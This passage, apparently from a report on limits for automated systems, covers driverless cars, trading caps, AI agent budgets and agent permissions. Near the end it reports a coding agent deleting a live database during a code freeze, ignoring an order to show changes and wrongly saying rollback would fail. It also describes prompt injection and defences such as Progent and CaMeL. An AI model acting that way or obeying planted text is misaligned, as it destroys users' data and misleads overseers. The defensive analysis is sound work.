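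5. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, which takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. If it can safely reach the hard shoulder, it stops there.
6. The system turns itself off. The car will not move again until someone drives it, and the system stays unavailable until the engine has been restarted.

If an automated car travels at a constant 130 km/h until it brakes, the first warning has to come at least 524 metres before the end of the motorway.

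This procedure suits changes the car can detect in advance, such as a motorway exit or gathering fog, but helps much less with sudden ones. If roadworks come into view at 150 metres, the car reaches them in about four seconds, before the ten seconds are up. The regulation therefore requires the system to keep driving throughout the handover and to be able to stop by itself if the lane is blocked.

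Each car also carries a recorder that stores the time of each handover request, the reason for it and the software version. An investigator can use this record to establish whether the person or the system was driving. But the clock may be off by a second, and a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres in that time, so a crash during a handover could still be hard to attribute.

### Tesla's Autopilot and the advised domain

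In May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove into a lorry that was crossing a highway in Florida, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown, who was using Autopilot, a level 2 system. Regulation 157 would not have allowed a lane keeping system on that road, because traffic could cut across it, but Autopilot still worked there. Fortune (2017) reported that drivers could use Autopilot at up to 90 miles per hour on some roads.

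The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, faulted Brown for relying too much on the automation. His car had warned him seven times to put his hands on the wheel, New Equipment Digest reported. But the board also said that drivers would keep misusing such systems unless they could be used only in the conditions they were designed for. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in that restriction.

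The other five described what they would do. Tesla had still not officially responded four years later, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. In a statement that BloombergNEF quoted in 2017, the company said Autopilot had helped reduce crashes. After another fatal crash in Florida in 2019, Tesla told investigators that domain limits do not apply to level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is appropriate to use them.

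Tesla's argument fits the definition of level 2, in which the driver supervises throughout. An enforced limit would also deny the system to attentive drivers on ordinary roads, where it might help them. But the argument depends on drivers staying attentive. The seven warnings Brown received suggest that the limit and the supervision both failed because they relied on him.

The NTSB has no power to regulate. In 2020 it asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which does, to find out whether using Autopilot outside its intended domain posed an unreasonable risk (NHTSA, 2020). In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings, extra checks when drivers used automatic steering away from controlled-access highways, and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly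 failed to pay attention.

The update did not block the system on unsuitable roads. In April 2024 the regulator opened another inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because cars with the new software had also crashed. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Seven years after the NTSB's recommendation, drivers still largely decided whether to use the system only on suitable roads.

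### Robotaxis in mapped areas

A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers, usually at level 4. Its operator confines it within a geofence, a boundary on a digital map, and passengers cannot get a ride to an address outside it. Passengers cannot loosen this limit on area, although the operator can redraw it.

Operators have often changed the limits on where their cars drive. The International Energy Agency estimates that private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles in more than two dozen major cities, according to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Waymo, the largest American operator, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. It later added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and in November 2025 it began taking passengers on motorways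 in its three oldest markets.

Expanding in stages lets a company gather evidence in one area before it moves to the next. Some of that evidence is public, because American rules require companies to report crashes of automated cars. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo compared crash rates over the company's first 7.14 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The cars' rate of 0.41 injury crashes per million miles was based on only about three crashes. By March 2026 the cars had driven more than 220 million miles, and EVwire reported Waymo's claim that they had been in 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 per cent. These figures imply the rates in the second row.

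| Miles without a driver | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.14 million, to October 2023 | 0.41 | 2.80 | 85% |
| 220 million, to March 2026 | About 0.7 | About 3.9 | 82% |

The two benchmarks differ, partly because the mix of cities changed, so rates cannot be compared across the two rows. The reduction hardly changed as mileage grew thirtyfold, which is good evidence that the early result was not due to chance.

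The figures to March 2026 are the company's own. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles to January 2025. It compares crash rates for 11 types of crash with human benchmarks drawn from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. According to Human Progress's summary of the results, Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at junctions than human drivers, 92 per cent fewer with pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer with cyclists.

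These differences are too large for a small error in the benchmarks to account for, but the benchmarks do have weaknesses. Human drivers fail to report many minor crashes, so researchers estimate how many are missing. The human figures also include drunk drivers and old cars without modern brakes, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. If a company suspends its service in a storm, its cars avoid some of the most dangerous conditions that people drive in. Waymo employees did much of this research, although outsiders can check the crash reports.

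Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so 220 million miles of average driving would lead to two or three. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have roughly a 7 per cent chance of driving that far without a death.

Waymo measured these crash rates over 56.7 million miles, almost all on city streets, so they are little guide to how its cars would handle a tyre bursting at 110 km/h. A company that opens motorways to its cars therefore starts with much weaker evidence for those roads than its total mileage suggests.

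### What the domain missed in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. The car moved off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

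The car was inside its domain, on a street where it had permission to operate and in ordinary weather, so its limits on roads, hours and speed would not have made it stop. The engineering consultancy Exponent, whose analysis accompanied an investigation Cruise had commissioned, found that the woman's legs were in view of one camera the whole time. The software detected them briefly but never identified them as part of a person.

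A domain lists the conditions a car will drive in, but it cannot cover everything that might happen in those conditions. Cruise's engineers had presumably considered pedestrians and collisions separately, but they had not prepared the car for a person underneath it. Like the Patriot crews in Iraq, the car acted on a classification it could not independently check.

The worst of the harm also came from a manoeuvre meant to make the car safe. The car pulled over after the collision, when staying still would have been safest. Pulling over is usually better than blocking a lane, which is why Regulation 157 now requires fast automated cars to be able to do it. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software to keep them stationary after certain crashes. The change fixed the fault across the whole fleet, an advantage machines have over human drivers, but only after someone had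 been hurt.

A remote supervisor would probably not have prevented the dragging, because it began within seconds. Supervision of the company mattered more. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and said the company had misrepresented how safe its cars were. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report that omitted the dragging, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

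Newer rules put more weight on what happens after a car is on the road. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their cars pose no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring them in use. The forum's officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027. A notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries that belong to one of the two underlying treaties six months to object.

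Monitoring could reveal a case like the Cruise collision after the first injury or, better, after a near miss. But authorities can more easily check that a car detects objects 150 metres ahead than judge a manufacturer's argument that its risks are reasonable, so much will depend on how well they can question that argument.

### Who answers for the driving in Britain

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility for how an automated car drives between the person behind the wheel and a company. Under ordinary traffic law that person is responsible, which makes little sense if she was lawfully watching a film while the car drove itself.

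Before a car may legally drive itself, the government has to authorise it, and a company, often the manufacturer, has to accept responsibility for how it drives. The company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet that responsibility. While the self-driving feature is engaged, the company answers to the regulator if the car speeds or runs a red light. The regulator can fine the company, require changes, or suspend the authorisation. To be authorised, the car must drive safely and legally, and the Act requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

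The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while the feature is engaged. She keeps duties unrelated to driving, such as insuring the car and making sure that children wear seat belts.

Her duties as a driver return when she takes control, or when the car asks her to take over and she lets the time run out. The car has to give her enough time to respond, and it has to deal safely with the situation if she doesn't. In the motorway example, the company would answer for the driving during the authorised handover period, which might be ten seconds. After that she could be prosecuted, even if she was asleep and the car was already braking.

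Returning responsibility to her at that point gives her a reason to stay awake, and she is the only person in the car who could help. The rule is harsh if the warning came when few people could have understood what was happening on the road in time. Whether the scheme is fair therefore depends on how long the handover period is, which the company proposes and the government approves.

Nobody on board a robotaxi is in charge, so the Act requires a licensed operator to oversee the journey. It also makes it an offence for companies to withhold safety information or give false safety information. A company that reported a crash the way Cruise did could face prosecution. Someone injured by a self-driving car does not have to prove who was at fault, because a 2018 law makes the insurer pay first and then recover the money from the responsible company.

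The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the scheme needs further regulations before it can operate. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, private motorists in late 2026 still have no immunity and remain responsible for whatever their cars do.

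## Trading algorithms and caps on orders and spending

The most important limit on a program that trades shares is on scale, because the program can send more than a thousand orders a second. By the time a person notices a fault, it may have sent a hundred thousand bad orders. Brokers can cap the size of each order, the rate of orders or the total value at risk. Failures at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 suggest that the cap on total value matters most, and that it has to stop orders automatically.

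### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, published its findings on Knight in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

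The router still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally had its own limit on scale. A counter added up the shares traded for each customer, and the child orders stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router, and after that Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete. Knight did not test for this, and nobody was using Power Peg at the time.

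In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, the order setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and Knight did not require a second person to check.

On 1 August, orders with that flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without the counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for customers whose orders were already complete. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. By then Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions. Other investors also got worse or better prices than they should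 have. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10 per cent.

In the hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up but could not quickly tell where it came from. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so it started on them too.

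### A limit that could not stop anything

The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. If the position grew steadily to $6.65 billion over 45 minutes, it passed that limit in less than a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Its risk-monitoring program showed positions only after trades had happened, did not display the limits, sent no alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The limit worked only if a person remembered it, noticed that Knight had exceeded it, and found a way to stop the router.

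Knight did enforce some limits. One kept order prices within 9.5 per cent of the market price, but it did not apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. One trading group also had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses grew too large, so Knight knew how to build such a control.

Knight lost about 7 cents for every dollar of its unwanted position. At that rate, a $2 million limit that actually stopped the orders would have reduced the loss to about $140,000. The limit might also have interrupted legitimate business, since the account held positions from several sources.

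### What the American rule requires

The law already required Knight to have a cap of this kind. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, without any checks. Some relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls.

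The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital threshold set in advance. The broker must also reject orders that look like duplicates or that exceed sensible limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period. These financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A customer who wants to trade more has a reason to loosen them. The broker may delegate some other checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but remains responsible for them.

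The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but because of a drafting error that he did not notice, he certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

The staff who reviewed Knight's controls had mostly listed the existing ones and checked that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. After an earlier accident in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, Knight had changed the controls on that system but had not looked for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

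The rule, like the Geneva drafts on autonomous weapons, contains no figures. It leaves each broker to choose "appropriate" thresholds, but a regulator can examine the choice and punish a bad one. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The SEC did not have to prove that anyone intended the trades or identify who had missed the eighth server, because a broker is legally responsible for all trading under its identifier.

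### How much a faulty algorithm can trade

When the SEC adopted the rule, it gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. In general, the value of the unwanted orders is

$V = r \times q \times t$

where $r$ is the number of orders per second, $q$ is the value of each order, and $t$ is the number of seconds until someone stops the program. The loss is smaller than $V$, because the broker can sell unwanted shares again. The following table assumes that the exchange fills every order and that the broker loses 7 per cent of the value, as Knight did. The limits are invented.

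| Limit | Value traded after 2 minutes | Value traded after 45 minutes | Loss after 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $720 million | $16.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| $10,000 per order | $720 million | $16.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 10 orders per second | $7.2 million | $162 million | $11 million |
| $10 million in total | $10 million | $10 million | $0.7 million |

The limit per order makes no difference, because each faulty order is worth only $6,000. A limit of $5,000 would stop this algorithm but not one that sent twice as many orders half the size. Knight's 4 million trades averaged about 100 shares each, so no practical limit on order size would have blocked them.

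People also split orders to get under a limit, often for good reasons. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, a Citigroup client wanted to move a large shareholding in May 2018 by buying and selling the same shares at the same moment. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and got the first part through. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price. When the price fell back the next morning, Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

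A rate limit gives people more time to notice a fault, but losses keep growing until they notice it. Only a cumulative cap on orders or spending, like a cap on a weapon's engagements, limits the total however long the fault lasts.

The cap has to count orders before they leave. If the count runs $d$ seconds late, the program can trade up to

$V = C + r \times q \times d$

where $C$ is the cap. In the SEC's example, every second of delay lets through another $6 million. The count also has to include orders that have gone out but not yet turned into trades, which Knight's position limits ignored.

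A cumulative cap must be high enough for the busiest normal day, so a fault on a quiet day can do a lot of damage before the program reaches the cap. The cap can also stop a program halfway, after it has bought shares for a customer but before it has made the sale meant to balance them.

### Citigroup, 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so the software created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

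The trader checked a field that should have shown the value, but a price feed was down and the software used −1 as the price. It multiplied 58 million by −1 and showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five came from hard blocks, which reject an order outright, and the other 646 came from soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss. One soft block applied to baskets worth more than $100 million, but its warning didn't show the basket's total value because of the missing price data. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings at once without scrolling down, then clicked "OK" on a final window that showed a total of about $196 billion.

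| Stage | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created | None | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Soft blocks and final confirmation | None | $196 billion |
| Orders rejected for missing data or closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | About $25 billion |

The hard blocks stopped more than half the basket, and the soft blocks stopped none of it. But the hard blocks limited only the orders for individual stocks, to $2 billion or 200 million shares each. If the $444 billion had been spread evenly over 349 stocks, each order would have been worth about $1.3 billion, and the $2 billion limit would have stopped none of them. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the value of a whole basket since 2013. The FCA concluded that a hard block of this kind in London would have prevented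 the incident.

The trading algorithm also limited the damage, because it was set to spread the sales over the day. In 14 minutes it sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1 per cent of the total it had been given to sell. Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales.

The oversight staff did not stop the sale. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The trader cancelled the sale after noticing an unexpected position on another screen, and the second team sent an email 20 minutes later.

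Soft blocks are useful because an unusual order is sometimes correct, and a hard block tight enough to catch every typing error would also stop some good trades. Citigroup kept both kinds but strengthened the hard ones, adding a limit of $4 billion per basket and cutting the limit per stock to $250 million. A trader who entered 50 times the intended $58 million would still be under the basket limit, at $2.9 billion. Soft warnings would still matter in that case, and one clear message about the total would be more useful than 711 lines.

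The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million. According to the PRA, one of the rules Citigroup broke requires trading systems to have "appropriate trading thresholds and limits" and to prevent erroneous orders. Article 17 of MiFID II, the European Union's 2014 directive on financial markets, contains a nearly identical requirement, but neither rule specifies numerical limits.

### AI agents that spend money

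AI agents can overspend in much the same way. Suppose an agent gets stuck repeating a failed request to an online service at 10 cents a try. The service allows 60 requests a minute, and the agent's owner has capped each request at a dollar. The agent stays within both limits but spends $6 a minute. If nobody looks for 60 hours over a weekend, the bill is $21,600. A total budget of $50 would have stopped the agent in under nine minutes.

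*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which AI agents in 21 software projects overran their budgets. The cases come from public reports by users and developers. Khan looked specifically for overruns, so the collection shows that the problem recurs in independently built software, but not how common it is.

An agent can exceed its budget even when a program enforces it. In *Agent Contracts* (2026), a coordinating program divided a budget among three agents so that their shares never exceeded the total. It did this correctly in all 50 trials, but in one trial an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, used 56,000 before the program halted it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, explain that the scheme checks token use only between actions,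 so a single action that uses many tokens can take an agent over its limit. A trading algorithm can exceed its cap in the same way if the count is updated late.

The remedy is to set aside the highest possible cost before each action and return what is left over. Khan's software does this, and it stayed within its cap in every test with real models. But its default method set aside four to six times the actual cost, which left much of the budget idle. The method also does not guarantee that spending stays under the cap for models that reason before they answer, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on output does not cover.

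For purchases, the most detailed scheme is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google launched in 2025. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed permissions to pay. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a customer who will not be present at the purchase signs an "open" mandate with conditions. The agent finds a product and signs a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase, and the companies handling the payment check it against the customer's conditions. These checks must run in ordinary program code, not in a language model, so an agent cannot get past them with persuasive text.

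A sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets an agent pay one named shop up to $200 per payment and expires after an hour. A separate "budget" condition can cap the total over repeated payments, but then the companies checking the mandate have to keep a running count. The sample has no such condition. The protocol instead forbids an agent to present another open mandate unless the previous one has been rejected, which is an instructed limit. An agent that ignored it could make five payments of $199 and spend $995 in the hour unless one of the companies noticed.

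Limits on running totals are harder to build than checks on single payments, and some software does not yet enforce them. Farigate, a small vendor, says in its documentation that its product records a mandate's budget and recurrence conditions, and that enforcement is planned for later. These records would still help settle a dispute, because the signed mandates and receipts show what the customer allowed and what the agent bought.

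### Many agents under one budget

Budgets are harder to enforce when several agents spend at once. Suppose 20 agents share a budget of $100 and have already spent $90. They all check the balance at the same moment, each before making a $10 payment. Each agent sees that $10 remains and pays, as its instructions allow, so the total reaches $290.

Khan tested this situation with agents that shared a cap but did not coordinate their checks. They overspent in all 30 runs. When the software locked the balance, so that only one agent at a time could check it and deduct a payment, they did not overspend in any run. Khan found the same fault in 11 of the catalogued cases. The fix is simple, but someone has to remember to apply it, and it works only if all the agents can reach the same balance.

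The alternative is to give each agent its own share in advance. Zhu and Wang show how this can fail when a message gets lost. In their example, a coordinator is allowed to make two payments and allots one each to agents A and B.

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the confirmation never arrives.
3. The coordinator's software assumes that A has failed and takes back its allowance.
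4. B receives the allowance and makes another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through after all.

The agents have now made three payments with permission for only two, although every allocation looked correct at the time. Zhu and Wang solve this by treating A's allowance as spent until the payment service proves that the payment did not happen. The cap then holds, but some money may stay frozen permanently. They tested the design with formal models and simulated crashes, not with agents in commercial use.

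Delegation can also let agents spend more in total than a limit allows. Zhu and Wang describe a scheme called AIP, in which an agent carries a signed credential with a spending ceiling and can pass on credentials with the same ceiling or a lower one. The ceiling applies to each credential separately, so an agent with a $500 credential could pass $500 credentials to ten others, which could together spend $5,000 unless other software tracked the total. AP2 does not yet cover delegation between agents.

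None of these methods helps when the agents belong to different people, because nobody has set a total for them. The same gap exists in share trading, where Rule 15c3-5 caps each customer and each broker but not the market. If 40 brokers with caps of $500 million each ran algorithms that reacted to the same news, they could sell $20 billion of shares in a few minutes without any broker exceeding its cap. Exchanges can halt trading for everyone when prices fall too fast. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent would be a limit set by a service that they all use, such as a bank or an online shop. But the service would first have to recognise that thousands of separate, permitted purchases were part of the same problem.

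## Permissions that restrict what AI agents can do

In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing. The user, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, was building software with Replit's tool. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may alter the software. According to SFist (2025), the agent also ignored an instruction to show him all proposed changes before making them.

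When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced text that called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said the agent had "panicked". This text is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can generate a plausible account of its behaviour whether or not it is true. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent also told Lemkin that rolling back the database would not work, but that he recovered the data himself.

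Lemkin's orders were instructed limits. The agent could still change the production (live) database, so the data was safe only while the agent complied. According to The Stack, Lemkin asked on X how anyone could use the tool in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database".

An enforced permission would have prevented the loss. Replit could have given the agent a login that worked only on a separate development database used for testing. The same command would then have destroyed only test data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible", and the company began separating the two databases automatically "to prevent this categorically", Tom's Hardware reported. Read-only access to the live production database would also have protected the data. Someone still has to move finished changes into the live system, and that step needs its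 own permission.

### Least privilege

Replit's fix applies least privilege, the rule that programs and users get only the permissions they need. Saltzer and Schroeder set out this rule in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. In one of their examples, an airline reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but he cannot print the passenger list. If the police ask for the list, he has to pass the request to a manager, who is the right person to decide.

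Least privilege mainly reduces the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to check when someone misuses a permission. Saltzer and Schroeder call the person or program that holds permissions the "unit of accountability". If an agent uses its owner's login, accountability becomes unclear because the log lists the agent's actions under the owner's name.

To make least privilege work in practice, the system should check every access and refuse anything that nobody has expressly permitted. If someone leaves a legitimate action off a list of permissions, the system refuses it and a user complains, whereas with a list of prohibitions, the system allows any dangerous action that someone forgot to include, and perhaps nobody notices until it does harm.

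*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five levels. The right-hand column shows how each level applies to the researcher's email agent from the opening example.

| Level | What the permission covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the agent has | Email and calendar, but no payments |
| Use | Whether the current step needs the tool | No sending while the agent is only sorting messages |
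| Arguments | The recipient, file, amount or content | Only addresses inside the institute |
| Data | How much a tool returns to the model | Messages without their attachments |
| Delegation | What the agent can pass to another agent | A scheduling agent gets the calendar but not the mailbox |

The right restriction also depends on whether a tool reads or writes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) suggests that a read-only search tool might safely accept text from anywhere on the web. A tool that sends email, updates a database or runs code might need its inputs to come from the user's request, a verified source or explicit approval.

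A permission list resembles a limit on a weapon's target types, since both specify the permitted objects in advance. The list is easier to apply because a mail server can match an address exactly, while a weapon's sensor may confuse a bus with a personnel carrier. But a weapon does only one thing to its targets, while many of an agent's tools can do many different things. A shell, a program that runs typed commands, can read, copy, send and delete files and start other programs. A browser can buy a ticket, publish a post or close an account. In the Replit case, permission to run database commands would have covered both looking up one record and deleting all of them. A useful permission therefore has to specify the action and the object as well as the tool.

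Agents don't reliably choose the weakest tool that will do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests over 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 per cent of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tries instructing agents to prefer weaker tools and training them to treat a more powerful one as a last resort. Both remedies may reduce the risk, but an agent that has the powerful tool can still use it.

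### Text that redirects an agent

An agent can also do harm because of something it reads. In a prompt injection attack, text causes a language model to follow instructions that its user did not intend. In the indirect form, an attacker puts the instructions in a webpage, email or document that the agent reads while doing its task (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text in much the same form, and it cannot reliably tell which to follow.

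This makes an agent's surroundings very hard to foresee. The officers who set limits for the Patriot batteries could at least have learned which aircraft would be in the sky, but someone who sets limits for an agent with a mailbox cannot anticipate everything that people might write to it. She can still decide what the agent is able to do after reading a message, and these permissions hold regardless of what the message contains.

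Developers can also train models to resist injected instructions, or screen text before the agent reads it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) argue in *The LLMbda Calculus* that screening is an arms race, in which attackers answer each detector with a new evasion and no detector gives a guarantee. Screening can still be useful, and one tool did well in a recent comparison described below.

### An agent that books travel

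Suppose the researcher asks an agent to book her trip to a conference in Lisbon. She gives it these permissions, which expire on Friday, and the system blocks everything else.

| Tool | Permission |
|---|---|
| Email | Read messages from the conference organisers; send only to the researcher |
| Calendar | Read the two weeks around the conference; change nothing |
| Travel site | Search; book one return flight and one hotel in her name |
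| Passport details | Pass to the airline only |
| Payment card | Pay the travel site only, up to €900 in total |

While comparing hotels, the agent opens a page where someone has planted an instruction to email the guest's passport details to a stranger. Even if the agent follows the instruction and nothing identifies the page as hostile, the mail server rejects the message because the researcher is the only permitted recipient.

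Suppose an organiser's email gives the wrong week for the conference. The agent reads the email, sees that the researcher is free that week, finds a cheap non-refundable flight, books a hotel nearby and pays €870. She loses the money, and if she doesn't check the booking she may also miss her talk. The agent had permission for every step. Checking each step individually would not have caught the problem, because the same steps would have been right if the date had been right.

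She could prevent this by typing the dates herself or by requiring the agent to ask before it buys anything non-refundable. Either change would leave her with more of the work. She would also have to think of it beforehand, and people tend to write permissions to prevent theft rather than typing errors.

### Progent: rules for each tool call

For a task like booking a trip, writing the permission list by hand could take longer than the task itself. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the list and an ordinary program enforces it.

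1. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a language model turns the user's request into rules that name the permitted tools and inputs.
2. Each time the agent tries to use a tool, the program compares the attempt with the rules. If no rule allows it, the program blocks it and returns an error, so the agent can try another way.
3. As the agent learns more, the language model may propose new rules.
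4. A solver, which is software that checks logical statements exactly, works out whether the new rules would allow anything that the old ones did not.
5. If they would not, they take effect at once. If they would, they need approval.

If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that a policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only when

$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$

The software can therefore narrow the agent's permissions on its own, but must ask before widening them. On the Lisbon trip, it could narrow "book one hotel" to one particular hotel, but it would have to ask before letting the agent email that hotel. Saltzer and Schroeder recognized the underlying difficulty. They wrote that to know whether someone can open a file, one must also ask whether he can change the file's permissions, and whether he can change who may change them.

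Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. In these tests, attackers plant instructions in the material that the agent reads. With an agent running on GPT-4o, 39.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without a defence and 1.0 per cent succeeded with Progent. The agent completed about as many of its tasks with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent.

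These results come from an unfavourable setting in which the software approved every request for wider permissions. Most of the protection came from the initial rules, which alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed those rules and every request to widen them, no attacks succeeded.

Most failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues eliminated these failures with hand-written rules, which used information the language model did not have.

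### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

Progent's rules restrict what the agent does with a tool, but they do not follow a piece of information from one tool to the next. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" language model sees the user's request but no outside text. It writes a short program for the whole task.
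2. A "quarantined" model reads the outside text and extracts what the program needs, such as the price of a room. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every piece of data with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy and allows or denies the call.

The planted instruction on the hotel page would reach only the quarantined model, which cannot send email. That model might still return a false price or the wrong hotel, so the labels restrict what the program can do with its answers. Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of control "putting strings on information". Their example was a tax adviser who may see a client's income but must not pass it to a firm that compiles mailing lists.

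Labels that record who may see a piece of data can stop some harms that come from combining permitted steps. The travel agent may read the researcher's calendar and fill in the airline's booking form. If it writes on the form that she has to be home by Thursday for a hospital appointment, it breaches her privacy, even though each step is permitted. CaMeL could label the calendar data as visible only to her and stop the agent from submitting the form. But the agent also used the calendar to choose the return date, so the same policy might block the whole booking.

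Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished but completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs (37.5 per cent). With the checks off, it completed about twice as many ordinary runs but let a few attacks through. Favourable reports of CaMeL's usefulness should therefore state whether the checks were on.

Planning before reading blocks many attacks even without labels. Garby and colleagues examined 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed a step that would never appear in a plan for the task, such as transferring money when the user had asked for a summary of recent payments.

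### The designs of 2026

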